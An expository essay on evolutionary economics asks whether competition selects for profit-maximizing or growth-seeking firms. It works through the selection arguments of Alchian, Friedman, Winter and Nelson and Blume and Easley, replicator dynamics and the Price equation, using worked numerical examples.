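# Does market competition favor firms that seek growth over firms that maximize profit?

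## The argument that competition leaves only profit maximizers

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit, so that the survivors behave as if they did. Since about 1950, economists have used it to defend the assumption, made in most models of markets, that every firm takes the most profitable course open to it. Many managers, when asked, describe doing something else. If the hypothesis holds, those descriptions matter little, because firms that stray far from maximum profit will eventually disappear.

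Growth-seeking firms are a good test of the hypothesis that competition leaves only profit maximizers. A growth-seeking firm gives up some profit, or some of the money it could pay its owners, to become larger or grow faster. If the hypothesis is right, it should lose out to firms that don't. Yet it may end up with more customers and more plant than those rivals, and if competition works through the expansion of successful firms, it is not clear that it will eliminate a firm that expands. The answer depends on what the firm gives up and how success is measured.

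### One firm's accounts

Take a manufacturer with $1,000,000 of capital, meaning the plant, stock and cash that its owners have put in or left in. In one year it sells 60,000 units at $10 each, for sales of $600,000. Each unit costs $6 to make, and rent, wear on machinery and other fixed costs come to $120,000, so total costs are $480,000. *Profit* is what remains: $120,000, or 12% of capital. The owners take $72,000 of this as *payout*. The other $48,000 stays in the firm as *retained earnings*. The *reinvestment rate*, the share of profit that the firm puts back into its own expansion, is therefore 40%. If the firm has no other source of money, its capital grows at the rate of profit times the reinvestment rate:

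growth of capital = 12% × 40% = 4.8% a year

The *cost of capital*, which does not appear in the firm's accounts, is the return that investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. A project must earn at least this much to be worth funding. If the cost of capital is 8%, the owners could have made $80,000 by putting their million dollars into another business, and this firm earned $40,000 more than that. A firm that earned exactly $80,000 would be earning what economists call a normal profit.

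Writers use "growth-seeking" for at least three different departures from these accounts.

The firm can grow faster by reinvesting more of the same profit. If it keeps $96,000 and pays out $24,000, its capital grows by 9.6%. If the added capital also earns 12%, the firm wastes nothing, and the owners have less cash today but a larger business. Because that return exceeds the 8% cost of capital, an owner who cared only about long-run wealth might well ask for this.

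**Producing more than the profit-maximizing output.** The firm must cut its price to $9 to sell 75,000 units. Sales rise to $675,000, costs rise to $570,000, and profit falls to $105,000. Suppose demand is linear, with price equal to 14 − q/15, where q is output in thousands of units. Profit in thousands of dollars is then 8q − q²/15 − 120, which peaks at q = 60. Each additional unit between 60,000 and 105,000 increases sales but reduces profit.

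The firm again keeps $96,000 but has good uses for only half of it. It puts the other $48,000 into a project that earns 5%, or $2,400 a year, which is less than the cost of capital. The owners would have earned $3,840 a year on the same money elsewhere.

The table compares the four firms, in thousands of dollars. The overproducing firm keeps the original 40% reinvestment rate, and capital earns the same return as before, except in the weak project.

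| | Original firm | Reinvests more | Overproduces | Funds a weak project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 600 | 600 | 675 | 600 |
| Profit | 120 | 120 | 105 | 120 |
| Payout | 72 | 24 | 63 | 24 |
| Retained earnings | 48 | 96 | 42 | 96 |
| Capital a year later | 1,048 | 1,096 | 1,042 | 1,096 |
| Profit in the following year | 125.8 | 131.5 | 109.4 | 128.2 |

In the first year, the firm that reinvests well and the firm that funds a weak project have identical books, so nobody could tell them apart. Even in the second year, the firm with the weak project earns more profit in dollars than the original firm. The loss is visible only in comparison with the $3,840 that the owners could have had.

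In the same table, the result of selection depends on whether it is measured by the number of surviving firms, share of sales, or share of capital. All four firms make money, so a count of survivors shows no selection. The overproducing firm has the largest share of sales but the smallest share of capital. A count of survivors can also mislead because it ignores firm size. If nine small profit maximizers share a market with one growth-seeking firm that makes half the sales, nine in ten survivors maximize profit, but half of what customers buy comes from a firm that does not.

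### Alchian's claim

The selection argument grew out of a dispute over whether managers think in the terms economics textbooks use. The dispute followed a 1939 argument by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs and ignore the textbooks' marginal calculations. *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, by the historian Levallois (2008), recounts that Armen Alchian of the University of California at Los Angeles came to regard both sides as irrelevant.

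Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) starts from the point that "maximize profit" gives a manager no guidance under uncertainty. Each possible action has a spread of possible profits, and the spreads overlap. If one action has a higher average profit but a wider spread than another, neither can be called the profit-maximizing choice. The manager needs some further criterion to choose between them.

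Alchian argued that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their motives, reasoning or luck. He insisted that this requirement is weaker than maximizing profit, because survival depends on a firm's position relative to its actual competitors. He compared it to a race, where the award goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf."

Alchian gave chance a large role in determining which firms survive. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveler planned a route. He also used a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when the players first drew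 level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's survival for a hundred years is therefore poor evidence of foresight unless one knows how many firms started.

He still considered economics useful. Suppose wages rise and every businessman reports that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor per unit of capital now have a cost advantage and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm in the industry will use less labor, as textbook theory predicts. The prediction concerns the direction of change in a population of firms and does not require any firm to have found the best possible mix of labor and machines.

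### Friedman's stronger claim

Milton Friedman relied more on selection in his 1953 essay on the method of economics. He argued that even if habit or chance drives a firm's behavior, the firm will prosper and "acquire resources with which to expand" whenever that behavior happens to match informed maximization of returns. When it doesn't, the firm will tend to lose resources and can survive only if someone adds more from outside. He therefore thought economists could accept the assumption that firms maximize returns, as a summary of the conditions for survival.

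The accounts above show how the two claims differ. Suppose a market contains only two kinds of firm: one that makes 75,000 units and earns $105,000, and one that makes 90,000 units, which it can sell only at $8, and earns $60,000. Alchian's argument implies that the first kind will do better. Friedman's "as if" assumption would lead an economist to predict that each firm makes 60,000 units, though none does. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), an introduction to a special issue of a management journal, calls Alchian's version much milder because it implies only that the firms that do well are better than their rivals, not that they are optimal.

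Friedman's version also omits a step that matters for growth-seeking firms. He moved from profit to resources to expansion without mentioning how much of its profit a firm pays out. The original firm earns $120,000, pays out most of it and grows by 4.8%. If the overproducing firm keeps all of its $105,000, it grows by 10.5%. The more profitable firm is sure to expand faster only if both firms reinvest at the same rate, or if outside money makes up the difference. In *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of this literature, Blume and Easley (2007) describe two ways that failing to maximize profit could drive a firm out: losses use up its retained earnings, or the capital markets refuse to fund it. A firm that makes a steady but less than maximal profit avoids the first, so its survival depends on investors.

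In 1951 Stephen Enke, a colleague of Alchian's, offered a way to connect the two positions. Blume and Easley quote his argument that where firms compete actively, rather than as isolated monopolies, only those close to the best possible position will earn the normal profits they need to survive. On this reasoning, rivalry lowers margins until even the best firm earns just enough to survive, so any firm that does worse earns too little. In the running example, suppose new rivals take $40,000 of profit from each firm. The original firm's profit drops to $80,000, exactly a normal profit, while the overproducing firm's drops to $65,000, below that level.

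This argument is the strongest reason to think that a firm that outperforms its rivals must also be maximizing profit. It depends on two assumptions. The first is that at least one firm in the market is at or near the optimum, since otherwise competition only forces firms to match the best existing firm. Alchian had already rejected the appeal to perfect competition as a "very implausible assumption." The second is that firms earning less than normal profit fail. But the overproducing firm still takes in $65,000 more than it spends, so it can pay its bills indefinitely if its owners accept a return of 6.5% when 8% is available.

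### How the two claims became one

Readers have understandably treated Alchian's and Friedman's arguments as one. Both men used the language of natural selection, and both held that asking managers about their motives does not test the theory. Friedman also refereed Alchian's paper and cited it in his own essay. Rosolino Candela, in a 2021 Econlib article, traces the label "Alchian thesis" to Mark Blaug, who in 1980 applied it to the view that economists may read their assumptions about motives as "as if" statements. That view is Friedman's, and Candela rejects the attribution to Alchian outright.

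Alchian's text gave the merger some support. Levallois reads him as trusting that an industry will converge on maximizing firms, and Alchian allowed that survival conditions may push firms toward an "unknowable optimum." But his conclusion warns that an economist who expects firms to arrive at the best action "may be pushing his luck too far." Together, the passages support a drift toward higher profit but do not establish how far it goes. This matters greatly for growth-seeking firms, because the drift can stop well short of removing them.

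### Early objections

Selection can act only on behaviors already present. Blume and Easley note that if no firm in an industry maximizes profit, no profit-maximizing firm can be selected. Alchian recognized this too, writing that success is chosen from the actions firms have actually tried. Imitation and experiment may supply better behaviors over time, and Alchian gave both a large place in his account, but he doubted that either would lead to the optimum. Trial and error reaches the optimum only if firms can compare each step with the alternatives and never have to do worse before doing better. He pictured a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can reach the top of one rock but cannot tell whether it is the highest. When conditions keep changing, firms also lose the ability to compare steps.

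In 1952 Edith Penrose, who later wrote a well-known theory of how firms grow, attacked the use of biological analogies in economics, as *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* (Levallois, 2011) recounts. She argued that an analogy explains something only if there is reason to believe that the two processes have enough in common. Firms and organisms differ in a central way, she held, because people in firms have intentions, above all the pursuit of profit, while the theory of natural selection doesn't require organisms to have any. She also objected on political grounds that talk of natural laws surrounds the growth of firms with an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draws attention away from human decisions and public policy. In support she cited John D. Rockefeller's remark that the growth of a large business is "merely a survival of the fittest."

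Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had added to an earlier draft because readers thought it would help. This seems a fair reply on the question of explanation, since the claim that loss-making firms close needs no biology. But it does not resolve an objection raised by Penrose and other critics, that Alchian never made clear what plays the part of heredity. For selection to change an industry, a firm that prospers under some policy must still follow that policy after it has grown. If firms switch policies at random, or with each new chief executive, the policy that earned one year's profits may be gone by the next. Penrose herself, in 1955, described a predisposition to grow as inherent in the nature of firms. She traced it to the businessman's search for profits, so in her view the aims of growth and profit usually coincided.

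Tjalling Koopmans made the objection that shaped later research. According to Blume and Easley, he argued in 1957 that economists should not justify the assumption of profit maximization by appealing to a selection process outside their models. If selection produces the result, they should model the selection. Doing so separates the claim that only maximizers survive from the claim that the economy behaves in the long run as it would if it had contained only maximizers from the start. The first might be true even if the second is false.

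Sidney Winter took up the task in a dissertation he finished in 1964, using simple formal models of an industry in which firms follow fixed rules and the successful ones expand. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions about several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned. He and Richard Nelson later built a version in which maximizers do take over when prices are fixed and the technology is open to all firms. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that when profits are random, a firm that maximizes the expected value of payouts to its owners can go bankrupt.

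## Growth from retained earnings

A firm that cannot borrow or sell shares can expand only out of what it earns. Winter started from this restriction when he built formal models of the selection argument. The restriction gives Friedman's claim a good chance of holding, because profit is then the only source of money for growth, and no outside investor can keep a badly run firm in business.

### Fixed rules and reinvested profit

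Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions would make selection reproduce the behavior of profit-maximizing firms. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, treats the essay as a critique of Friedman and notes that it is much less well known than the work it criticizes. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, presented a selection model of a competitive industry and a theorem about it (satisficing means settling for a result that is good enough). Winter and Nelson (1982) then based a book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, on this approach.

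The firms in the book want profit but do not calculate the most profitable course. Each follows decision rules, which are standing habits for choosing a technique, setting output or responding to a price. In every period a firm applies its rules at the going prices, then buys more capacity if it made a profit or contracts if it made a loss. The industry can change even if no firm changes its rules, because firms with profitable rules hold a growing share of its capacity.

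In the running example, the original, profit-maximizing firm earns a return of 12% and the overproducing firm earns 10.5%. Both reinvest 40% of profit, so their capital grows by 4.8% and 4.2% a year. If they start with equal capital and these returns never change, the profit maximizer has 64% of their combined capital after 100 years and about 95% after 500. Selection favors the profit maximizer, as Friedman expected, but with a gap of 1.5 percentage points in profitability, it takes centuries to reduce the overproducing firm to a small share.

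Profit maximizers end up with the whole market only if the early critics' conditions hold: some firm already follows the maximizing rule, and firms keep their rules as they grow. Firms must also reinvest at the same rate, as both did here, and the same rule must be the most profitable in every period. Winter and Nelson assume fixed prices and shared technology, which guarantees this last condition, as Blume and Easley explain in their survey. One firm is then the fittest whatever the others do, and it only has to keep growing. Winter (2008), in *Competition and Selection*, describes the claim that a firm must maximize profit to survive as an informal summary of a class of theorems, all of which need strong assumptions.

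Growth funded by profit can also lead to further growth. In simulations where firms compete by innovating, Winter and Nelson found that high productivity and profits made further success more likely, while decline led to further decline. An industry that began with many firms of equal size tended to become concentrated. The tendency was weaker when firms focused on imitating one another.

Fixed prices are the most doubtful of the conditions. Blume and Easley quote the book's warning that the "relative profitability ranking of decision rules may not be invariant" when market conditions change. Suppose two firms each have $1,000,000 of capital and sell the same product, which costs $6 a unit to make. One always makes 80,000 units and has fixed costs of $200,000. The other always makes 50,000 and has fixed costs of $100,000. At a price of $10, the larger producer earns $120,000 and the smaller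 one $100,000. At $9, they earn $40,000 and $50,000. Because the larger producer adds more output for each dollar of capital, expanding with its retained profits could lower the price enough to eliminate its profit advantage.

In some models with changing prices, only profit maximizers survive. In *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo 2009), one new firm enters the industry each period, with a random output that it never changes. Each firm accumulates its profits as wealth and leaves when its wealth falls below zero. Every entrant takes some demand from the others, so margins shrink until even small mistakes cause losses. In the long run, the only survivors have the best technology, face the best demand and happen to produce their profit-maximizing output. This is close to Enke's argument that rivalry leaves no room for error. The proof requires that each firm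 be tiny relative to the market and that entry be cheap.

Luo's result counts against overproduction, but it is a poor test of growth-seeking in general. The firms in his model never spend their wealth on expansion and only use it to absorb later losses. A firm that accepted a lower payout to grow would therefore gain no customers or capacity.

### Patience multiplied by return

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) let prices change and let owners decide how much to take out of their firms. Each firm has one owner, who lives forever and correctly foresees future prices. The owner receives the firm's revenue, spends part of it on consumption, and uses the rest to buy inputs, which become goods that the firm sells one period later. Owners cannot borrow or invest in other firms. Firms have constant returns to scale, so doubling the inputs doubles the output.

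In Blume and Easley's model, a firm maximizes profit if it gets the most revenue it can from the capital its owner leaves in it. The owner decides separately how much to leave in. A firm can therefore pay out almost nothing and still maximize profit in this sense, so the model can separate the effect of reinvesting more from the effect of using money badly.

Two numbers determine which firms survive. One is the owner's discount factor, β, which is below one and measures how much the owner values next year's income relative to this year's. A patient owner's β is close to one. The other is the marginal return on investment, R, which is the revenue that one more dollar of inputs brings in next year. If R is 1.10, an extra dollar of inputs brings in $1.10, for a profit of ten cents.

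Their Theorem 3.1 compares any two owners, here numbered 1 and 2. Multiply β by R for each owner in each period, and keep a running product over time. If owner 2's product becomes negligible relative to owner 1's, then owner 2's firm ends up with a negligible share of all capital, and its owner's consumption falls toward zero. In symbols, let y₂(t) be the capital in owner 2's firm at time t, Y(t) the capital in all firms, and c₂(t) owner 2's consumption. The theorem is then:

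if ∏ [β₂R₂(τ) / β₁R₁(τ)] → 0, taking the product over τ = 1, …, t − 1 as t → ∞,

then y₂(t) / Y(t) → 0 and c₂(t) → 0.

The reasoning starts from how an owner decides to save. Write λ(t) for the value to the owner of one more dollar to spend at time t. The owner saves up to the point where spending the dollar now and investing it for a period are equally attractive:

λ(t) = β × R(t) × λ(t + 1)

Applying this repeatedly shows that λ(1)/λ(T) equals the product of the βR terms from period 1 to period T − 1. Owner 1 cannot consume more than the economy produces, so an extra dollar never becomes worthless to owner 1. If owner 2's product of βR terms vanishes relative to owner 1's, the value of an extra dollar to owner 2 must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if owner 2 is left with almost nothing to consume.

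Blume and Easley point out that this path is owner 2's own best choice, because an impatient owner prefers to have more now and accepts a shrinking place in the market later. Other differences in taste, such as how strongly an owner dislikes swings in consumption from year to year, do not affect who survives.

When two owners are equally patient, β no longer affects the outcome and Friedman's conclusion holds again. A profit maximizer then eliminates any firm with a consistently lower return, even one in another industry, provided the lower-return firm does not become more productive as it invests more. When two profit maximizers have similar long-run returns but one owner is less patient, that owner's firm disappears.

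Blume and Easley also concede that a high discount factor can make up for a bad decision rule if the two are "correlated in some funny way." They treat this correlation as an oddity, but it would be common among growth-seeking firms, which accept low payouts and may also use some of their capital less profitably than they could. Whatever the reason for its low payouts, such a firm behaves like one with a very patient owner.

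### A more profitable firm against a more patient one

A less efficient firm can outgrow a profit-maximizing one if its owner reinvests more. This is easiest to see when prices are fixed. Suppose a profit-maximizing firm turns each dollar of capital into $1.10 of revenue, and its owner reinvests 95% of that revenue. Its capital grows each period by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. A less efficient firm turns each dollar into only $1.07, but its owner reinvests 99%, so its capital grows by a factor of 1.07 × 0.99 = 1.0593. If the two start with equal capital, the less efficient firm holds about 80% of the total after 100 periods.

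These percentages are shares of revenue, which includes the original dollar, while the reinvestment rates used earlier are shares of profit. The first owner reinvests 45% of profit and the second about 85%. With the preferences Blume and Easley use in their examples, an owner always reinvests a share of revenue equal to the discount factor, so the two discount factors would be 0.95 and 0.99.

A third firm combines the higher return with the higher rate of reinvestment.

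| | Impatient maximizer | Patient, less efficient firm | Patient maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per dollar of capital | $1.10 | $1.07 | $1.10 |
| Share of revenue reinvested | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Growth factor per period | 1.045 | 1.0593 | 1.089 |
| What $1 of capital becomes after 100 periods | $82 | $318 | $5,044 |

In this example, the patient maximizer beats both other firms. The less efficient firm wins the first contest because its owner reinvests more, but it would grow even faster if it used its capital well. It keeps its advantage only while no equally patient owner runs a more efficient firm.

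A patient firm can grow as fast as an impatient profit maximizer even if it is less efficient. The impatient maximizer earns a 10% return and grows by a factor of 1.045. A firm that reinvests 99% of its revenue matches that growth with a return of about 5.6%, but falls behind if it earns less.

The patient owner has more capital but takes out less income each period for about 120 periods. On $100 of capital, the impatient owner takes out $5.50 in the first period and the patient one takes out $1.07. An owner who cared mainly about income within a human lifetime would prefer the impatient owner's firm, even though it loses the market.

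At fixed prices all three firms grow forever, which cannot happen in a real market. Suppose instead that the first two firms sell the same product to a fixed set of customers, and the less efficient firm has taken over nearly all of the market. The price falls until that firm just maintains its size, at a return of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. At that price the maximizer's return falls in proportion, to about 1.038. The maximizer still earns nearly four times its rival's rate of profit, but its owner takes out 5% of revenue, so its capital shrinks by about 1.3% a period.

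This changes the meaning of Enke's argument that firms earning less than a normal profit fail. Without outside investors, the owner who controls most of the capital sets the lowest acceptable return. Here that return is 1%, and the firm that is disappearing earns more. Blume and Easley note more generally that if the only profit-maximizing firm belongs to an impatient owner, it can disappear, and the economy then keeps producing less than its resources allow.

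The growth-seeking firms of the running example also do well when growth comes only from retained earnings. The overproducing firm can match the original firm's growth by reinvesting only 46% of its profit instead of 40%. Even the firm that splits its retained earnings equally between projects earning 12% and 5% grows faster than the original firm. If it keeps reinvesting 80% of its profit, its profit grows by 80% × 8.5% = 6.8% a year. Theorem 3.1 does not cover this firm, because an owner who understood the weak projects would take more money out. The calculation assumes that managers make the decision and owners cannot overrule them.

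### When growth changes prices

Blume and Easley next used simulations to ask whether an economy that grows out of retained earnings settles down. They assumed that every firm maximizes profit with its own technology and that all owners are equally patient, which removes the effects described so far. The economy has two consumer goods, called cups and saucers here because the results depend on people wanting them together.

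In the first simulation, one firm turns a unit of input into 1 cup and 0.1 saucers, and the other turns it into 0.001 cups and 1 saucer. A parameter ρ sets how strongly consumers want the goods in a fixed proportion. The price of cups relative to saucers equals the ratio of cups to saucers raised to the power ρ − 1, so at ρ = −3, doubling that ratio divides the relative price by 16.

Let s be the cup maker's share of all capital. The two firms then produce x = s + 0.001(1 − s) cups and y = 0.1s + (1 − s) saucers, and the cup maker's share in the next period is:

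s′ = s × (x^(ρ−1) + 0.1y^(ρ−1)) / (x^ρ + y^ρ)

When ρ is above about −1.49, the shares settle at the levels that standard theory predicts for competing profit maximizers. Below that, they never settle. As ρ falls further, the shares first alternate between two levels, then cycle among four, and then move chaotically, with the cup maker's share ranging from about 20% to almost 100%. At ρ = −3, a cup maker with 70% of the capital would have 29% in the next period, then 94%, then 61%.

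The swings come from reinvestment. After a good year, the cup maker buys more inputs and makes so many cups that the price collapses and it takes a loss. The saucer maker then expands and does the same. Both owners see the fall coming, but they have nowhere else to put their savings, and with these preferences they reinvest the same share of revenue whatever return they expect. Both firms survive and maximize profit throughout, yet the economy never behaves as economists would predict for a market of profit maximizers. This supports the doubt that Koopmans raised in 1957. A firm's size or growth in any one period would also be a poor predictor of its prospects.

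The second simulation has four firms. Two specialize, and two make a broader mix. The table shows what each makes from one unit of input. The last column is an extra illustration of the effect of changing prices. It shows what $1 becomes after two periods if only saucers have any value in the first period and only cups in the second. It assumes that each unit of input costs $1, each valuable good sells for $1, and the firm reinvests all its revenue.

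| | Cups | Saucers | $1 after both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup specialist | 1 | 0.1 | $0.10 |
| Saucer specialist | 0.05 | 1 | $0.05 |
| Mostly cups | 0.9 | 0.15 | $0.135 |
| Mostly saucers | 0.3 | 0.7 | $0.21 |

An efficient economy would use only the specialists, because together they could outproduce either of the two mixed producers, even though no single specialist makes more of both goods than a mixed producer does. If the specialists divide a unit of input so that they make 0.9 cups, they also make about 0.195 saucers, while the mixed producer that makes 0.9 cups makes only 0.15 saucers.

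This happens when ρ is above −1.71. Below that, prices begin to alternate, and at −1.778 the firm that makes mostly saucers gains a lasting share of capital. The saucer specialist disappears at −5.243. At about −7.64 and below, both specialists are gone and only the two inefficient firms remain.

The last column of the table suggests why. Retained earnings compound, so one very bad period can cancel several good ones. A specialist does extremely well when its good is expensive and loses most of its capital when that good is cheap. The mixed producers never do as well in a good period, but they keep more of their capital through a full cycle. Separate specialists have no way to coordinate their investment, whereas a single firm that owned both technologies could move its capital to whichever good was about to become expensive. Blume and Easley conclude that if the specialists merged, the inefficient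 firms would vanish.

A better technology does not necessarily help a newcomer either. Blume and Easley took an economy with strongly complementary goods and only the two mixed producers, then added an entrepreneur with the cup specialist's technology. The entrepreneur lost everything, even when starting with a third of the economy's capital. They add that the result holds even if the inefficient firms do not maximize profit, so firms that do not maximize profit can drive out firms that do.

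The second result depends on extreme assumptions. At ρ = −7.64, doubling the number of cups per saucer would cut the relative price of cups to about 1/400 of its previous level, and firms in the model cannot store goods to sell in a better year. The result is a counterexample to a general claim and gives no evidence that any actual industry works this way. It also doesn't show that seeking growth gives firms an advantage, because every owner in the model reinvests the same share of revenue. The firms that gain are those whose returns hold up when prices swing. Both simulations also leave out capital markets, where investors who correctly foresaw returns would not fund a firm about to make a loss.

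### Firms with no direct rival

Differences in growth from retained earnings cannot eliminate a firm that is the only producer of something people want. Blume and Easley model two firms, each the only maker of one good, with equally patient owners. If one firm began to disappear, its product would become scarce, and both the product's price and the return on investing in the firm would rise without limit. So neither firm can disappear, however badly it chooses its production plans. The argument relies on their assumption that consumers value the last units of a good more and more highly as it runs out. A firm whose product had close substitutes would be much less protected.

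Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, reaches a similar conclusion for a monopolist that faces uncertain costs and demand. The monopolist uses retained earnings to buy contracts for next period's inputs, and it may misjudge which conditions are likely. The less accurate its beliefs, the lower its long-run profit, but the profit stays positive as long as the error in its beliefs is bounded. Leoni then lets other firms enter and compete by choosing how much to produce. If at least one entrant makes accurate predictions and the former monopolist does not, the former monopolist's profit almost surely falls to zero.

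## Market share dynamics and Fisher's principle

Comparing firms two or three at a time is impractical in a market with hundreds of them, so evolutionary economists, who study industries as changing populations of firms, use an equation from biology called *replicator dynamics*. In this equation, a firm's market share rises when its fitness is above the market average and falls when it is below. Fitness here means only a firm's growth rate, so a very fit firm can still earn little for its owners.

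### The replicator equation

Let sᵢ be firm i's share of the market's output and gᵢ the growth rate of its own output. The average growth rate, ḡ, counts each firm in proportion to its share. Then:

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ × (gᵢ − ḡ)

The left side is how fast the firm's share changes. The bracket is the firm's growth rate minus the market's, so a firm that grows 3% a year loses share if the market grows 5%. The factor sᵢ makes the change proportional to the firm's current share. A firm that grows one percentage point faster than the market gains 0.4 points of share a year if it has 40% of the market, but only 0.01 points if it has 1%.

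So far this is arithmetic, true of any market. It becomes a theory of selection once someone explains why some firms grow faster than others. Stanley Metcalfe of the University of Manchester offered an explanation based on costs. Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, applied replicator dynamics to competing firms, and Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2016), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, write out the basic model. Every firm sells the same product at one price, p, and puts a fixed portion of its profit into extra capacity. If firm i makes each unit at cost cᵢ, it grows at the rate:

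gᵢ = k × (p − cᵢ)

The bracket is the firm's profit margin. The number k is its propensity to expand, meaning the growth that each dollar of margin produces. It is higher when the firm keeps more of its profit or when capacity is cheap. Suppose for now that k is the same for every firm and that unit cost does not change as a firm grows, which economists call constant returns. Write c̄ for the average unit cost, again counting each firm by its share. The replicator equation becomes:

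dsᵢ/dt = k × sᵢ × (c̄ − cᵢ)

The price doesn't affect how market shares change, because a higher price speeds up every firm's growth by the same amount. A firm gains share whenever it produces more cheaply than the average.

### How fast average cost falls

As low-cost firms gain share, average cost falls. To find the speed, multiply each firm's cost by the change in its share and add up:

dc̄/dt = Σ cᵢ × k × sᵢ × (c̄ − cᵢ) = k × (c̄² − Σ sᵢcᵢ²) = −k × Var(c)

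Var(c) is the variance of firms' costs, the average squared distance from the mean. Under *Fisher's principle*, selection changes the average of a trait at a rate proportional to the trait's variance across firms.

If three firms have equal shares and unit costs of $6, $7 and $8, and each dollar of margin adds one percentage point to annual growth (k = 0.01), the variance of their costs is 2/3 and average cost falls by two-thirds of a cent a year. If the costs were $6.90, $7.00 and $7.10, average cost would fall one-hundredth as fast. Alchian had argued that economists could use selection to predict the direction in which an industry changes, and Fisher's principle also gives the rate of change.

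The process slows over time. After 100 years, the $6 firm makes about two-thirds of the output, and average cost is about $6.42 and falling by only 0.42 cents a year. Average cost can never fall below $6, the lowest cost of any firm. Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, describe variance as the fuel of selection, which runs out unless innovation supplies more.

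The principle is named after the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher, who stated in 1930 that a species' fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Biologists argued about this statement for decades. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, called its derivation and exact meaning a long-standing mystery. The economic version follows from the algebra above, so it doesn't depend on how Fisher's statement is interpreted or derived. Winter and Nelson noticed the resemblance to Fisher's theorem when they worked out a similar result for firms.

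### Customers who switch slowly

In Metcalfe's fuller version, which he developed further in a 1998 book, firms can charge different prices, and customers move gradually toward the cheaper ones. If the whole market grows at rate G and the average price is p̄, firm i's sales grow at the rate G + δ × (p̄ − pᵢ), where δ measures how readily customers switch. Each firm sets its price so that its sales and its capacity grow at the same speed. When all firms have the same k, this gives:

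dsᵢ/dt = [kδ / (k + δ)] × sᵢ × (c̄ − cᵢ)

If customers switch almost instantly, δ is very large and the term in square brackets is close to k, so the model reduces to the single-price model. If customers never switch, market shares never change. When δ equals k, selection works at half its full speed, so a high-cost firm lasts longer.

In this model, a growth-seeking firm has a high k. Suppose two firms have equal shares and the same $6 unit cost, the market grows by 3% a year, and δ is 0.01. One firm has k = 0.01 and the other k = 0.02. The firm with the higher k must charge less to sell its extra output, so it sets its price at $7.71, while its rival charges $8.57. It earns a third less on each unit but grows by 3.4% a year, compared with 2.6% for its rival. Costs affect market shares here only through what firms choose to invest. Bloch also emphasizes this link when summarizing Metcalfe's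 work in *Neo-Schumpeterian Price Theory with Sraffian and Post-Keynesian Elements*.

### The Price equation

Fisher's principle requires each firm's cost to stay the same while selection works. A more general formula drops this requirement. George Price, who worked on evolutionary genetics for only about seven years, as Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, recounts, found a way to split any change in a population's average into two parts. Let z be a trait of firms, such as unit cost, profit margin or reinvestment rate. In the form that Andersen and Holm use:

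Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E(ω × Δz)

Here ω is a firm's market share at the end of a period divided by its share at the start. The covariance, Cov(ω, z), measures selection between firms and is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to gain share. E(ω × Δz) is the average change in the trait within firms, weighted by their market shares at the end of the period.

The proof takes one step. Write s and z for a firm's share and trait at the start, and s′ and z′ for the same things at the end. The change in the average is:

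Σ s′z′ − Σ sz = Σ (s′ − s)z + Σ s′(z′ − z)

The sum containing (s′ − s) measures the effect of customers moving between firms while the firms themselves stay the same. It equals Cov(ω, z) because the average of ω is one. The sum containing (z′ − z) measures the effect of changes inside firms. Fisher's principle is the special case where nothing changes inside firms and growth is a linear function of the trait.

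The Price equation holds for any set of numbers, so it explains nothing by itself. Metcalfe and Ramlogan (2006), in *Creative Destruction and the Measurement of Productivity Change*, point out that such accounting is compatible with any theory of why firms grow or improve. The equation is useful because it divides a change in an industry average into the part due to shifts in market share between firms and the part due to changes within firms.

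### The most profitable firm can lose share

Suppose three firms called Ash, Birch and Cedar sell the same product but reinvest different shares of their profit. For simplicity, assume that each dollar of capital supports a dollar of yearly sales. A firm's profit margin on sales then equals its return on capital, and its propensity to expand equals its reinvestment rate.

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Market average |
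|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Profit margin | 10% | 8% | 5% | 8.4% |
| Share of profit reinvested | 40% | 90% | 100% | 67% |
| Growth rate | 4% | 7.2% | 5% | 5.16% |
| Market share after 1 year | 49.45% | 30.58% | 19.97% | |
| Market share after 50 years | 23% | 62% | 15% | |

Only Birch gains market share. Ash is the most profitable firm but loses share because it pays out 60% of its profit. Cedar reinvests all of its profit and grows faster than Ash, but it also loses a little share because its 5% growth is just below the market's 5.16%.

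The covariance of margin with growth is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. In squared percentage points, that is 42.28 − 8.4 × 5.16, or about −1.06. Selection therefore lowers the average margin from 8.40% to 8.39% in a year. If all three firms reinvested 60% of profit, selection would raise the average margin to 8.42%. Both changes are small, but if the original growth rates last, Birch eventually takes the whole market and the average margin settles at 8%.

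Fisher's principle still applies to growth. Average growth rises from 5.16% to 5.18% in the first year, even as the average margin falls. Selection favors the product of margin and reinvestment, much as it favors the product of patience and return in Blume and Easley's theorem.

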